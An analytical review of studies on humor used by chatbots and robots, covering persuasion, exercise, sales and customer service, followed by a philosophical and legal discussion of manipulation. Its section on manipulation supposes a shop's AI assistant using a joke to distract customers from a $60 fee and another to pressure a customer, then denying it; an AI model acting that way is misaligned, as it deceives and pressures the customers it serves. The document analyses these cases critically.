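This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experimenters couldn't randomly assign people to find Bradley funny. Suppose the jokes had no effect, but half the participants like chatbots and accept six of Bradley's ten suggestions, while the other half don't and accept four. If 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half find the jokes funny, the amused people will accept 5.4 suggestions on average (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4) and the unamused people 4.6. The jokes would still appear to have made Bradley more persuasive.

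Comparing everyone who received jokes with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. But in this experiment, the two groups didn't differ very well in how funny they found Bradley, because a considerable share of the people who received no jokes also judged Bradley funny.

The result might also mean that bad jokes reduce an adviser's influence, rather than that good jokes increase it. In Bitterly and colleagues' interview experiments, a joke that was met with silence sometimes lowered the joker's status. If jokes make an adviser more persuasive to the people they amuse and less persuasive to everyone else, the average effect could be close to zero.

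Bradley's advice was also good, so people who followed it did better at the task. The experiment can't show whether amused people would have followed bad advice just as readily.

### Cooperating with a joking partner

Kulms and colleagues avoided the problem of splitting people by how amused they were. They randomly assigned 80 people to play a game with a virtual character that either joked or made similar remarks without the jokes. For example, the joking version said it should look at the rules again with its reading glasses, and the other version didn't mention the glasses.

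The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. In each of 38 rounds, the person and the character chose between a green project and a blue one. Each earned 5 if both chose green and 4 if both chose blue. If they chose differently, the one who chose blue earned 7 and the other earned 3. A higher total gave people a better chance of winning a €25 voucher. Half the participants played with a character that chose green about two-thirds of the time, and the other half with one that chose blue about two-thirds of the time.

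People smiled and laughed more with the joking character, but they cooperated with it no more often than with the serious one (p = .99). The character's own choices affected cooperation more than its joking did. People chose green in 12.2 rounds with the cooperative character and 9.2 with the selfish one.

Jokes may still have had an effect, despite the p-value of .99. Judging by the spread of the results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about three fewer cooperative rounds to three more, or a d of roughly 0.44 in either direction. That range includes humor's average effect on persuasion, a d of 0.26. The character also never asked anyone to cooperate, because the experimenters didn't let it negotiate, so the experiment didn't test whether a joke makes a request more effective. It found no evidence that jokes alone made people more generous, which agrees with what Dunbar and colleagues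 found after people laughed at a comedy.

The jokes did change what people thought the character had done. Afterwards, people rated how far they agreed that their partner had mostly chosen green or mostly chosen blue. On this five-point measure of cooperation, the joking character scored 2.84 and the serious one 3.15, although both followed the same rules for choosing. The difference was barely statistically significant. Kulms and colleagues suspect that the joking character seemed unserious. But some of its jokes were also mildly rude, including one about a previous player who couldn't even have managed a game of Uno, so people may have expected it to play selfishly.

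Humor also improved only one of the five aspects of rapport in the questionnaire. Awkwardness was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower with the joking character. People's general mood was no better. A joke can evidently make a conversation with a machine less awkward without making people treat the machine any better.

### A robot guard and people who cut in line

People often ignore robots that tell them off. In one study, a robot asked 160 people to stop using their phones while walking, and about half didn't comply. Ushijima, Satake and Kanda (2024) cite that earlier study in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting*. They wanted to know whether a security robot would do better with a joke when someone cuts in line.

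A robot the researchers had stationed at an event saw fewer than one offender a day, too few to study, so they simulated a line outside an exhibition. They paid 100 professional writers to think up things for the robot to say, and the writers produced 500 humorous phrases. The researchers paired each phrase with 26 of 13,000 simulated situations, which varied in who was cutting in line and who was waiting, including their age, gender and clothing. For each pairing, three people imagined being the offender and rated from 1 to 7 how uncomfortable the phrase made them and whether it would make them consider stopping.

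Discomfort greatly reduced the effectiveness of some phrases. One told the offender that the customers were "not sorted by how soon they will die", and it scored 6.67 for discomfort and 2.33 for effectiveness. A gentler one, about the artwork crying when people cut in line, scored 1 for discomfort and a perfect 7 for effectiveness.

Ushijima and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict how effective each phrase would be in a given situation. Guessing the average every time gave a typical error of 1.44 points. Using the wording and the situation reduced this to 1.36. Having the network first predict the discomfort and use that as an input reduced it to 1.34, a statistically significant but very small improvement. Only three people rated each pairing, so much of the remaining error may come from differences in people's taste, which no model could predict from the phrase alone.

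Discomfort didn't always make a phrase less effective, either. The researchers mention that people found one sarcastic remark, about how fascinating the exhibition must be, both unpleasant and effective.

In the final experiment, 350 adults watched a video in which someone of their own age group and gender ignored the robot and cut in line. They then watched two more videos, in random order, in which the robot addressed them directly, once with a humorous phrase the system had chosen for the situation and once with a typical phrase. After each, they rated how likely they would be to stop. Ratings averaged 5.27 out of 7 for the humorous phrases and 4.65 for the typical ones, a standardized difference (d) of about 0.4.

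This is a clear difference in a fairly large sample, but nobody in the experiment had cut in line or had anything to lose by backing down, so people may have overstated how readily a charming robot would change their minds. Each person also saw both kinds of phrase, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find.

The comparison favored the jokes in another way. The system picked from the five humorous phrases with the highest predicted effectiveness out of 500, while the typical phrases were the five that the writers had suggested most often. A fairer test would have used the same method to find the most effective plain phrases. Some of the "humorous" phrases were also hardly jokes. One of the system's top choices for a man and a boy was to say that the little children were lining up with excitement too. This gives the man a reason to feel ashamed, and it might work just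 as well without humor.

### A chatbot that encourages people to walk

The best evidence that a machine's jokes can change behavior comes from *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 66 people, mostly students in their twenties, to a humorous chatbot, a plain chatbot or no chatbot. Over ten days, people in the two chatbot groups had five conversations about exercise on the messaging app Telegram, covering techniques such as setting goals and planning when to walk. The researchers wrote the plain chatbot's dialogue, and OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote it in a friendly, joking style for the humorous one. Where the plain chatbot asked whether a missed goal had been too ambitious, the humorous one asked whether the person's feet were "on strike demanding higher wages".

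Participants' phones counted their steps, and each evening they filled in questionnaires about the chatbot and their motivation to exercise. The averages were:

| Group | Steps per day | Engagement (10 to 50) | Motivation (11 to 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous chatbot | 8,349 | 35.3 | 44.5 |
| Plain chatbot | 6,210 | 31.6 | 43.8 |
| No chatbot | 6,466 | – | 43.7 |

People with the humorous chatbot walked about a third more than those with the plain one, a statistically significant difference. The plain chatbot did no better than having no chatbot. People in the humorous group also walked more than they had the week before, while the other groups' step counts didn't reliably change. This makes it less likely that the humorous group happened to contain keen walkers. However, Sun and colleagues tested each group's change separately, which is weaker than testing whether the humorous group's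 increase was larger than the others'.

The effect is surprisingly large. Based on the spread of step counts in the table's two chatbot groups, d is roughly 0.56, about three times the average effect that Walter and colleagues found on intentions. Behavior is usually harder to change than intentions, and effects detected in small experiments tend to be overestimates. With 66 people in three groups, a few enthusiastic walkers could change a group's average a lot.

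The two chatbots differed in more than their jokes. The humorous one also added fun facts, and GPT-4 could tailor its replies to what people had typed. Someone who mentioned a reason for not exercising might get a fact about that problem. Participants may have walked more because the chatbot seemed to listen, or because the facts were interesting. A third chatbot with the same facts and tailoring but no jokes would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of the jokes.

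Sun and colleagues also examined why the humorous chatbot worked. They estimate that it added 718 steps a day by making people more engaged (95% confidence interval 145 to 1,508). The estimated increase through motivation was only 64 steps, which could easily be chance. They conclude that engagement fully explains the effect, because the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant.

That conclusion is too strong. The part that engagement doesn't explain was an estimated 1,468 steps, about twice the part it does explain. It wasn't statistically significant because the estimate was so imprecise, with an interval from −145 to 3,013. Also, engagement was measured by asking people in the evening whether they agreed with statements about the chatbot, such as that they would like to continue working with it. Someone who had enjoyed a long walk that day may have felt more kindly toward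 the chatbot that suggested it. The experimenters didn't assign engagement at random, so the analysis can't rule this out.

In an earlier experiment, *Motivating Health Behavior Change with Humorous Virtual Agents* (Olafsson et al., 2020), each participant talked to both a humorous virtual counselor and a plain one about either exercise or eating more fruit and vegetables. Motivation rose more after the humorous conversation. The jokes were friendly and written by people, and the researchers chose them partly for how funny and relevant they were. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people walked more without reporting more motivation. A motivation questionnaire therefore seems a poor substitute for counting steps, at least until someone measures both in a larger experiment.

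### Teaching an agent that makes fun of itself

A machine's jokes can also affect how hard people work for it. In *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?* (Ceha, Lee and colleagues, 2021), adults taught an agent called Sigma to classify rocks. They read short articles, then taught Sigma by choosing sentences from them or explaining things in their own words. They could also correct its notes and quiz it.

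The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of Sigma, all curious and enthusiastic. One told affiliative jokes, such as saying that a rock's worst enemy is paper. Another made self-defeating jokes about how badly it learned. The third made neutral remarks, such as saying that the topic was interesting. Each version had an 80% chance of adding a remark after an activity, so the joking versions didn't talk more often than the neutral one. The researchers recruited 58 people and analyzed results from 53.

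People who got the affiliative jokes chose to teach for longer, apparently by about eight minutes in a session meant to last 40. It isn't clear that they worked harder, because they used one of the more demanding activities, comparing two rocks, less often than people with the neutral version did. Six of the 18 wanted fewer jokes.

Compared with people who had the neutral version, those who heard the self-defeating jokes more often explained things in their own words, which takes more effort than picking a sentence from an article. But they were less likely to correct or quiz Sigma, and they seemed to enjoy teaching it less. One participant said the jokes "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job".

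That complaint probably depends on the relationship. A student's jokes about learning nothing reflect badly on the teacher. The laundry joke shouldn't have this effect, because it isn't the customer's fault that the assistant has no experience with washing machines. But an assistant that jokes about still not understanding a question might make the person who asked feel inarticulate.

None of this changed how much people learned about rocks. The three groups also reported similar effort, interest in the task and liking for Sigma. People rated the joking versions as having more of a sense of humor but not as significantly funnier, so the results may apply more to mediocre jokes than to good ones.

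Ceha and colleagues conclude that affiliative humor increased motivation. They base this partly on higher scores for "external" motivation among people who heard it, which they take as a sign that these people were working for Sigma's sake. But "external" on this scale means reasons outside the task, including payment, so these participants may just have been thinking more about their $15 gift card. The researchers also ran a large number of tests on only 53 people, including many on how participants' own humor styles affected their responses, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance.

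### Newer language models

Outside sales and customer service, no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how much a language model jokes and then recorded what people did. Recent experiments have mostly collected ratings. In *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability* (Velentza and Bosser, 2026), for example, people evaluated AI-generated jokes told by a robot, so the ratings measure their reactions to the jokes, not to any request.

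Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to answering this question in *The Artificial Personality Model*. Humor is one of seven traits in their original model of a machine's personality, which they tested in three experiments with 395 people, partly using live chatbots built on language models. They found that a chatbot's personality affected users' satisfaction, their sense of its social presence and their intention to keep using it. But someone may well intend to keep using a chatbot and still ignore its suggestions.

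Health advice would be a natural place to measure behavior. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write first-person stories about people who overcame an obstacle to healthier habits. The stories were either humorous or plain, and either fixed or tailored to the reader's difficulties. Thirty-one people aged 61 to 82 each read one story of each of the four kinds, presented as posts by other older adults. Tailoring made the stories more relatable and relevant. Humor made them more engaging but did not by itself increase empathy or relatability, even though these readers said they enjoyed humor a great deal (6.32 out of 7 on average).

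The humorous and plain versions of the fixed story also had different narrators, Mary and Jack, so readers may have been responding partly to the characters. Because the readers only rated and discussed the stories, we don't know whether any of them took up the habits they read about.

If tailoring matters more than jokes, it could also explain some of the extra walking in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where only the funnier chatbot tailored its replies.

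## When does an AI's joke become manipulation?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on most accounts it is manipulative to use a joke to keep a customer from noticing a fee and acceptable to use one to help the customer remember a good argument. Many other jokes are harder to judge because the answer depends on why the assistant made the joke and what the customer understood afterwards.

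Suppose the assistant in the washing machine shop makes these four jokes to different customers:

- **The cupboard joke** eases a hard truth. Repairing the customer's old machine would cost more than replacing it. The assistant explains this and adds that the machine is now a cupboard with a window.
- **The breakdown joke** makes a sound argument memorable. A three-year plan costs $180, a typical repair costs $150, and most machines need no repairs in that time. The assistant says that buyers of this plan pay for a breakdown whether they get one or not.
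- **The sock joke** draws attention away from a fee. The assistant says that another plan covers parts and labor, with a $60 charge per visit, but sadly not missing socks, and asks whether to add it to the order. The customer laughs and says yes without taking in the charge.
- **The neighbor joke** puts pressure on a customer who has just turned down a plan. The assistant supposes that the downstairs neighbors like surprises. When the customer objects, the assistant says it was only joking, then offers the plan again.

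### Accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Read strictly, the idea covers only influences like the popular image of subliminal advertising, so nagging and guilt trips wouldn't count as manipulation. Read loosely, it covers any influence that isn't a reason, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. All four jokes bypass reason in the loose sense, since even the breakdown joke persuades partly by being funny, but none does in the strict sense, because the customer hears and understands the words.

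Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection well, but it fits nagging and guilt-tripping less well because people usually notice them. Gregory Whitfield, a political theorist, looks instead at whether the manipulator's methods make their intentions obscure and deniable.

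In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers guilt trips as well as tricks, but it depends on what counts as a weakness. Everyone has limited attention and nearly everyone enjoys a joke, so if these traits count as weaknesses, the definition could cover ordinary uses of humor to persuade.

Michael Klenk argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. On his view, they can manipulate someone without hiding anything or looking for a weakness.

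*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation specifically for AI. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behavior by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make people's decision-making worse or less their own. Neither definition requires intent, which avoids an argument about whether software has intentions.

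None of these definitions mentions jokes, so the table shows what they seem to imply:

| Joke | Hidden influence | Playing on a weakness | Indifference to reasons | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Depends on the motive | Rational |
| Breakdown | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Depends on the motive | Rational |
| Sock | Probably manipulative | Manipulative, if deliberate | Manipulative, if careless or deliberate | Manipulative |
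| Neighbor | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The cupboard joke might make the customer doubt the bad news and pay for a pointless repair, even though the customer hears the news and can see that the assistant is softening it. In Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments, humor made listeners doubt the facts. The assistant could reduce the risk to the customer by giving both prices before joking.

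The customer can check the breakdown joke's argument against the prices, and the argument would be just as good without the humor. El-Sayed and colleagues also think rational persuasion has to suit its audience, so arguments in jargon the listener can't follow don't count. A joke that makes a point easier to grasp fits that idea well.

On Klenk's account, the company could be manipulating its customers even with a sound argument. It would be doing so if it had tried out a hundred lines and kept this one only because it brought in the most business, without caring whether it was true. Some people will accept this, because a company that is right only by luck will mislead its customers when a false line sells better. Others will think this is a judgment of the company rather than of the joke. Either way, customers couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether the company cared about the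 truth.

The sock joke is the clearest case of manipulation, although the assistant told no lies. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that people can manipulate someone's attention as well as their beliefs, by getting the person to focus too much on something that matters less to the choice. Susser and colleagues might not call the $60 charge hidden, because the customer could have scrolled up and found it, but people seldom look for something they don't know they missed. If the assistant had repeated the charge just before asking for a decision, there would be little to object to.

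If the assistant made the sock joke without meaning to distract anyone, Rudinow wouldn't call it manipulation, because his definition requires an attempt to influence someone in one of these ways. El-Sayed and colleagues still might, if the joke was likely to make customers overlook the charge.

The customer notices the pressure in the neighbor joke and objects to it, so the joke isn't hidden influence. Whitfield's version fits this case better, since saying "only joking" lets the assistant deny that it was applying pressure and makes the customer look humorless for complaining. A sincere apology would normally end the sales pitch, so repeating the offer suggests that the assistant took nothing back. Guilt is sometimes appropriate, though. If leaks from this model often damage the homes below, the customer has a good reason to think about the neighbors, and the assistant could say so directly.

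### Is a joking assistant worse than a serious one?

People often joke to get past awkward moments, and this hardly seems sinister. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts some of it as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes better, but he thinks this kind of manipulation is a "social lubricant" and isn't bad. On his view, the cupboard joke could be both manipulative and kind. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people use "manipulation" as a criticism, so part of this disagreement is about how the word is used.

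An assistant has to adopt some tone, and a serious one can influence people too. Eisend's analysis suggested that humor reduces credibility. If so, an assistant that joked throughout a conversation and turned serious only to make a doubtful claim might make that claim seem more credible than it should. Banning jokes wouldn't stop an assistant from using a serious tone to make doubtful claims seem credible, and it would also rule out the breakdown joke.

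A similar argument comes up in the debate about nudges, which are subtle changes to the way a choice is presented, meant to lead people to choose better. Defenders of nudges argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. A good reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that passengers on a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle someone to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, an assistant can't avoid having a tone, but this doesn't justify choosing the tone that best hides a fee.

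Human salespeople also joke and work for someone else, but El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to worry more about AI. It can adjust its approach to each reply and influence someone in small steps over a long period, and nobody reviews most of its conversations. The researchers see little inherent harm in personalization, because giving people the reasons that matter most to them is part of rational persuasion. But personalization also makes manipulative tactics more effective. An assistant that remembers which jokes a customer likes could use them to explain a difficult clause or to hurry the customer past it.

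A company could also use manipulative jokes without meaning to. Suppose it tests thousands of jokes and keeps the ones that sell the most warranties, which would require only a large number of customers and a record of their purchases. The sock joke might sell well because customers who hear it overlook the $60 charge. Nobody at the company would have to know why it worked, or even read it. On Klenk's account, this would still be manipulation.

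There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that critics of manipulative advertising greatly overestimate the power of ads. The average effect of humor on people's intentions is also small, although that average comes from messages that were not tailored to individuals.

A joke can be wrong even if it does no damage. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of persuasion, such as a loss of autonomy, from harm caused by its outcome. Someone who buys the plan because of the sock joke may be glad to have it when the pump fails, but the assistant still interfered with an informed choice. A customer who turns down a plan because of the breakdown joke may be unlucky, need three repairs and lose money despite having received honest advice.

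Jokes can also build rapport, which El-Sayed and colleagues consider somewhat risky in itself because it makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. They list six features of AI that contribute to trust and rapport, including politeness, flattery and mimicry. Humor isn't on the list, but they don't claim the list is complete, so the omission isn't evidence that humor is safe.

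Their other objection to rapport is that AI has no emotions or bonds, so an AI that seems to have them may deceive people. That premise is controversial. In January 2026, Anthropic published guiding principles for its Claude models in which it entertained the possibility of "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). But some jokes avoid the problem whether or not the premise is true. The laundry joke, for instance, makes clear that the customer is talking to a machine. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that people need such reminders to reduce the risk of manipulation. The customer still wouldn't learn from the reminder why the assistant was joking or who profits from the warranty.

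### Developers' own rules

OpenAI's rules address manipulation more directly than joking. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, commits the company not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but kept its basic red lines. A sales campaign that tuned misleading jokes to millions of customers would seem to cross the red line on manipulation, though it is less clear that a single misleading joke would.

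The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values, including honesty and helping people to act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the latter as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. By that standard, the breakdown joke is fine and the sock joke isn't. The new version also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, so an assistant shouldn't trick customers into buying a warranty even if it thinks they need one.

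OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, so when its models joke probably depends largely on the broader values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show how a model should handle difficult cases. That would be a particular problem for humor, because the same sentence can be friendly to one customer and insulting to another.

The rules also have to work for businesses that build products on these models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the rules, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". A shop's assistant has an agenda, which is to sell things. The 2026 version lets businesses direct their own applications within limits that OpenAI sets. A shop can presumably ask for a cheerful assistant that recommends its warranties, but shouldn't be able to ask for one that jokes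 whenever a fee comes up.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. Nolan reports that the company moved away from training Claude to follow a simple list and now tries to teach it how to think. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. This approach could suit humor, because nobody can write a rule for every joke, but outsiders may find it harder to say in advance which jokes Claude should refuse to make.

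In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, intended to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code's main concern as keeping humans in control of very powerful AI. Microsoft's design guidance, *Responsible AI*, has more to do with everyday conversation. It warns that a badly chosen voice and tone can lead people to rely on AI too much or trust it for the wrong reasons. It tells designers not to suggest that an AI has emotions or social bonds, and to use the first person only when this is functional and factual. A strict reading of the first-person rule might exclude even the laundry joke, which is factual but has no practical function. The sock joke would pass if the assistant never said "I", although it is much more likely to mislead someone.

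AI models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, using AI judges to decide whether their answers followed published rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. Both scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In these comparisons, the judge came from the same company as the model, so it may have shared some of the model's blind spots. Both models are now old, and the scores are weak evidence of how well current ones follow the newer rules.

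### Could the law ban a joke?

Apart from laws on companion apps, the most relevant ban is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the draft wording legislators were considering in 2023, which covers AI that uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be likely to.

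The sock joke might count as a purposefully manipulative technique if the company had chosen it to hide the charge. Material distortion would be harder to prove. If the joke raised sales from 10% to 13.5% of customers, as in the earlier warranty example, about a quarter of the buyers (3.5 ÷ 13.5) would not have bought the plan without the joke, but nobody could say which ones. The sales figures also would not show whether those customers had missed the charge or liked the assistant more. To find out, someone would have to ask buyers what they thought the plan cost.

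Proving significant harm is an even bigger obstacle, because $60 is a small loss for most people. The 2023 wording also covers harm to groups. If each of the 35,000 extra buyers among a million customers paid for one visit, they would lose $2.1 million in total. A court or regulator would have to decide whether many small losses add up to significant harm. Significant harm would be much easier to show if a medical chatbot joked someone out of having chest pain checked. Even then, the company could argue that it never designed the chatbot to manipulate anyone.

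Ordinary consumer law may fit the sock joke better. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans businesses from hiding important information, or presenting it unclearly, when this is likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. The directive doesn't require significant harm. The shop could reply that it stated the charge in plain words, so the case might depend on whether an average customer would have noticed the charge.

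Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, goes further and proposes a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks lawmakers need only a rough definition of the kinds worth regulating. They could, for example, require an assistant to repeat every fee right before asking for a decision. That rule would deal with the sock joke without a court having to work out why the assistant told it.

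## What does humor do in sales and customer service chatbots?

A joking chatbot can make shoppers say they are more willing to buy or to leave an email address, and one field experiment suggests that jokes also help a shop close deals. When a chatbot makes a mistake, joking about it sometimes wins forgiveness and sometimes makes customers less satisfied. Most of this evidence comes from people who were imagining that they were customers, and most of the studies used prewritten lines instead of conversations with current language models.

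### The greeting

In *Should Your Chatbot Joke?*, Lekaviciute, Auruskeviciene and Reardon (2023) built a website for a made-up gift shop. A chatbot greeted each visitor with either a humorous message or a neutral one of similar content and length. Visitors typed a reply and filled in a questionnaire. The humorous greeting raised engagement, meaning how curious and involved people felt, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. It also made people feel more attached to the chatbot and more willing to leave an email address for future offers.

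The reported increases are 0.54 points for attachment and 0.58 for willingness to leave an email address. These figures appear to leave out the part of the effect that came through engagement, which the researchers estimated at about 0.7 points for each outcome. Adding the two parts gives an increase in willingness of nearly 1.3 points, or a d of about 0.7, which is roughly four times the average effect on intentions that Walter and colleagues found.

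There are reasons to distrust such a large effect. Lekaviciute and colleagues recruited 227 people but analyzed only 103. Participants were supposed to tell the chatbot that they wanted help finding a gift, and most of those excluded had replied in some other way. The greeting could have affected how people replied, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. In a separate test, people rated the neutral greeting 3.59 out of 7 for funniness, which is oddly high for a message without a joke and suggests some of them weren't reading carefully.

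The researchers in this experiment asked people only whether they were willing to give the shop an email address. They didn't ask for the address itself because they expected people to withhold real details from a fake website.

Humor may help a chatbot more than it helps a human agent. In *The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*, Shin, Bunosso and Levine report three experiments in which humor raised satisfaction with the service when a chatbot used it but not when a person did. They suggest that joking makes a chatbot seem less cold. In the 1999 experiments by Morkes, Kernal and Nass, by contrast, jokes made a partner more likable whether participants believed it was a human or a computer. Customers may already expect a human agent to be friendly.

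### A friend who works for the shop

A shop can also make its chatbot friendly without jokes. In the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *Friend vs. Sales Assistant*, 1,000 people in Germany watched a short video of a chatbot selling a raincoat. The chatbot acted either as a friend who cared about the shopper's preferences or as a sales assistant for the store. People who saw the friend version were more inclined to buy the coat and found the chatbot more convenient, but they didn't feel significantly more connected to it.

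The two versions gave the same product information, but they differed in more than friendliness. The sales assistant wore a uniform, looked older and warned that stock was limited. The pressure may have put people off. A polite sales assistant that didn't mention the stock might have done as well as the friend.

Unlike the laundry joke, the friend persona can also mislead customers by implying that the assistant is on their side even if the shop has told it to favor the most profitable plan. Customers who know that an assistant works for the shop can take that into account when it recommends the three-year plan.

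### A joke before a real offer

The best field data come from *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020), a study at a US retailer that buys used clothes from its customers. In late 2018, 323 people described their clothes to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger and received a cash offer. Right before the offer, the chatbot told one of four inoffensive jokes to just under half of them, chosen at random, and asked the others to wait a moment. The researchers separately randomized whether the chatbot had a human name and a casual manner, and whether it paused as if typing.

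About 8.4% of the customers, or 27 people, accepted the offer and got a shipping label. The joke raised this rate by an estimated 6.7 percentage points, which would be a very large gain for a shop. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 points, and the result could have changed a great deal if a few customers had acted differently. The estimate also assumes that the joke worked equally well with or without the other humanlike features, because a fuller analysis was too imprecise to be useful. Schanke and colleagues call these results "far from conclusive".

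These customers were selling old clothes, and agreeing to mail them in for cash is less risky than paying for a three-year warranty. It is unclear whether a joke would be as effective at selling the warranty.

The experiment is also a rare test of whether a joke makes real customers less careful in judging an offer. The retailer normally paid $3.50 per item, and the researchers randomly raised or lowered each offer. If the joke had this effect, the size of the offer should have mattered less to customers who heard it.

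The joke made almost no difference to how strongly customers responded to the price, but this estimate is also very imprecise. An extra dollar per item could have raised the completion rate by 10 points more after a joke than without one, or by 10 points less.

Customers were more sensitive to price when the chatbot had all three humanlike features than when it had none. Schanke and colleagues suspect that a humanlike chatbot makes people think about fairness or start negotiating. If so, making a chatbot more human doesn't always make customers less guarded. The separate analysis gives no sign, however, that the joke itself caused the change.

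### Giving away personal details

A customer who enjoys talking to a chatbot might tell it more than necessary. In *Humanizing Chatbots*, Afrouzi and Farivar (2025) propose an experiment to test whether humor increases people's sense of social presence, their trust and their willingness to disclose personal information. They describe the theory and design but report no results.

Schanke and colleagues recorded what information real customers shared with the retailer's chatbot. After making its offer, the chatbot asked for the size of the shipping box, then for a mailing address, a legal name and a phone number. Among customers whose chatbot had no humanlike features, 2.3% gave a phone number. That rate was 7.8 percentage points higher with one feature, 7.1 with two and 13.6 with all three. The features had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on whether customers gave the box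 size. The researchers suggest that a humanlike chatbot makes people more comfortable sharing sensitive information.

I wouldn't credit humor with this result, because the analysis counted features without separating the effect of the joke from the effects of the name or the typing delay.

The baseline also rests on very few people. Each feature went to about half the customers, so only around 40 would have had none of them, and 2.3% of 40 is about one person. The retailer also needed these details to complete the deal, so customers who liked the offer may have given more information because they wanted to sell their clothes. A better test would have the chatbot ask for something the shop didn't need, such as a date of birth, and see whether a joke made people more likely to provide it.

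### Joking about being AI

Advertisers who disclose that they use AI risk putting customers off. *Alleviating Aversion to Artificial Intelligence in Digital Advertising with Humorous Disclosures* (Karpinska-Krakowiak, Hajduk and colleagues) tests whether a joke in the disclosure reduces this risk.

In their first experiment, 240 people rated two jokes labeled as written by either AI or a professional copywriter. The better joke scored about 3.5 out of 7 with either label. The weaker joke scored 2.45 when people thought a copywriter had written it and 1.85 when they thought AI had. Such labels had almost no effect in Bower and Steyvers's experiment, so the AI label may lower ratings only when the joke is bad.

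The next experiment put the joke in the notice itself. An ad for a made-up backpack brand stated that AI had created all of it. For some of the 215 participants, the notice added that if the ad wasn't a masterpiece, the Wi-Fi was to blame for "sending mixed signals". Their purchase intentions averaged 3.40 out of 7, compared with 2.91 for those who saw the plain notice. The joke helped, but both averages were below the midpoint of the scale.

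A third experiment, with 586 people and an ad for a burger restaurant, also included notices stating that AI had not created the ad. The average purchase intentions were:

| Notice | AI made the ad | AI did not make the ad | Penalty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2.92 | 4.42 | 1.50 |
| Less funny joke | 3.25 | 3.87 | 0.62 |
| Funnier joke | 3.85 | 4.70 | 0.85 |

Karpinska-Krakowiak and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that a sufficiently funny notice can bring the marketing results of AI-made ads close to those of human-made ads. The funnier of the two jokes cut the penalty for AI-made ads by a little over 40%, but the remaining gap was still statistically significant. The less funny joke appears to have reduced the penalty even more, but mainly because it made the human-made ad less appealing, and it didn't significantly improve intentions for the AI-made ad.

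The joke apparently doesn't stop the notice from informing people. Asked who had made the ad, on a scale from 1 (entirely human) to 7 (entirely AI), people who saw the AI notices averaged 6.42, compared with 2.32 for those who didn't. Humor made people doubt an unflattering admission in Bitterly and Schweitzer's experiments, but these readers believed this one, possibly because every version stated the fact plainly before any joke.

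A notice may also be meant to let people adjust their trust, and the joke could interfere with that. The researchers found that the humorous notice made the ad's author seem psychologically closer, and people who felt closer were more inclined to buy. Feeling close to the author also went along with seeing it as more like a person, so a notice that no person wrote the ad may have made its author seem more human.

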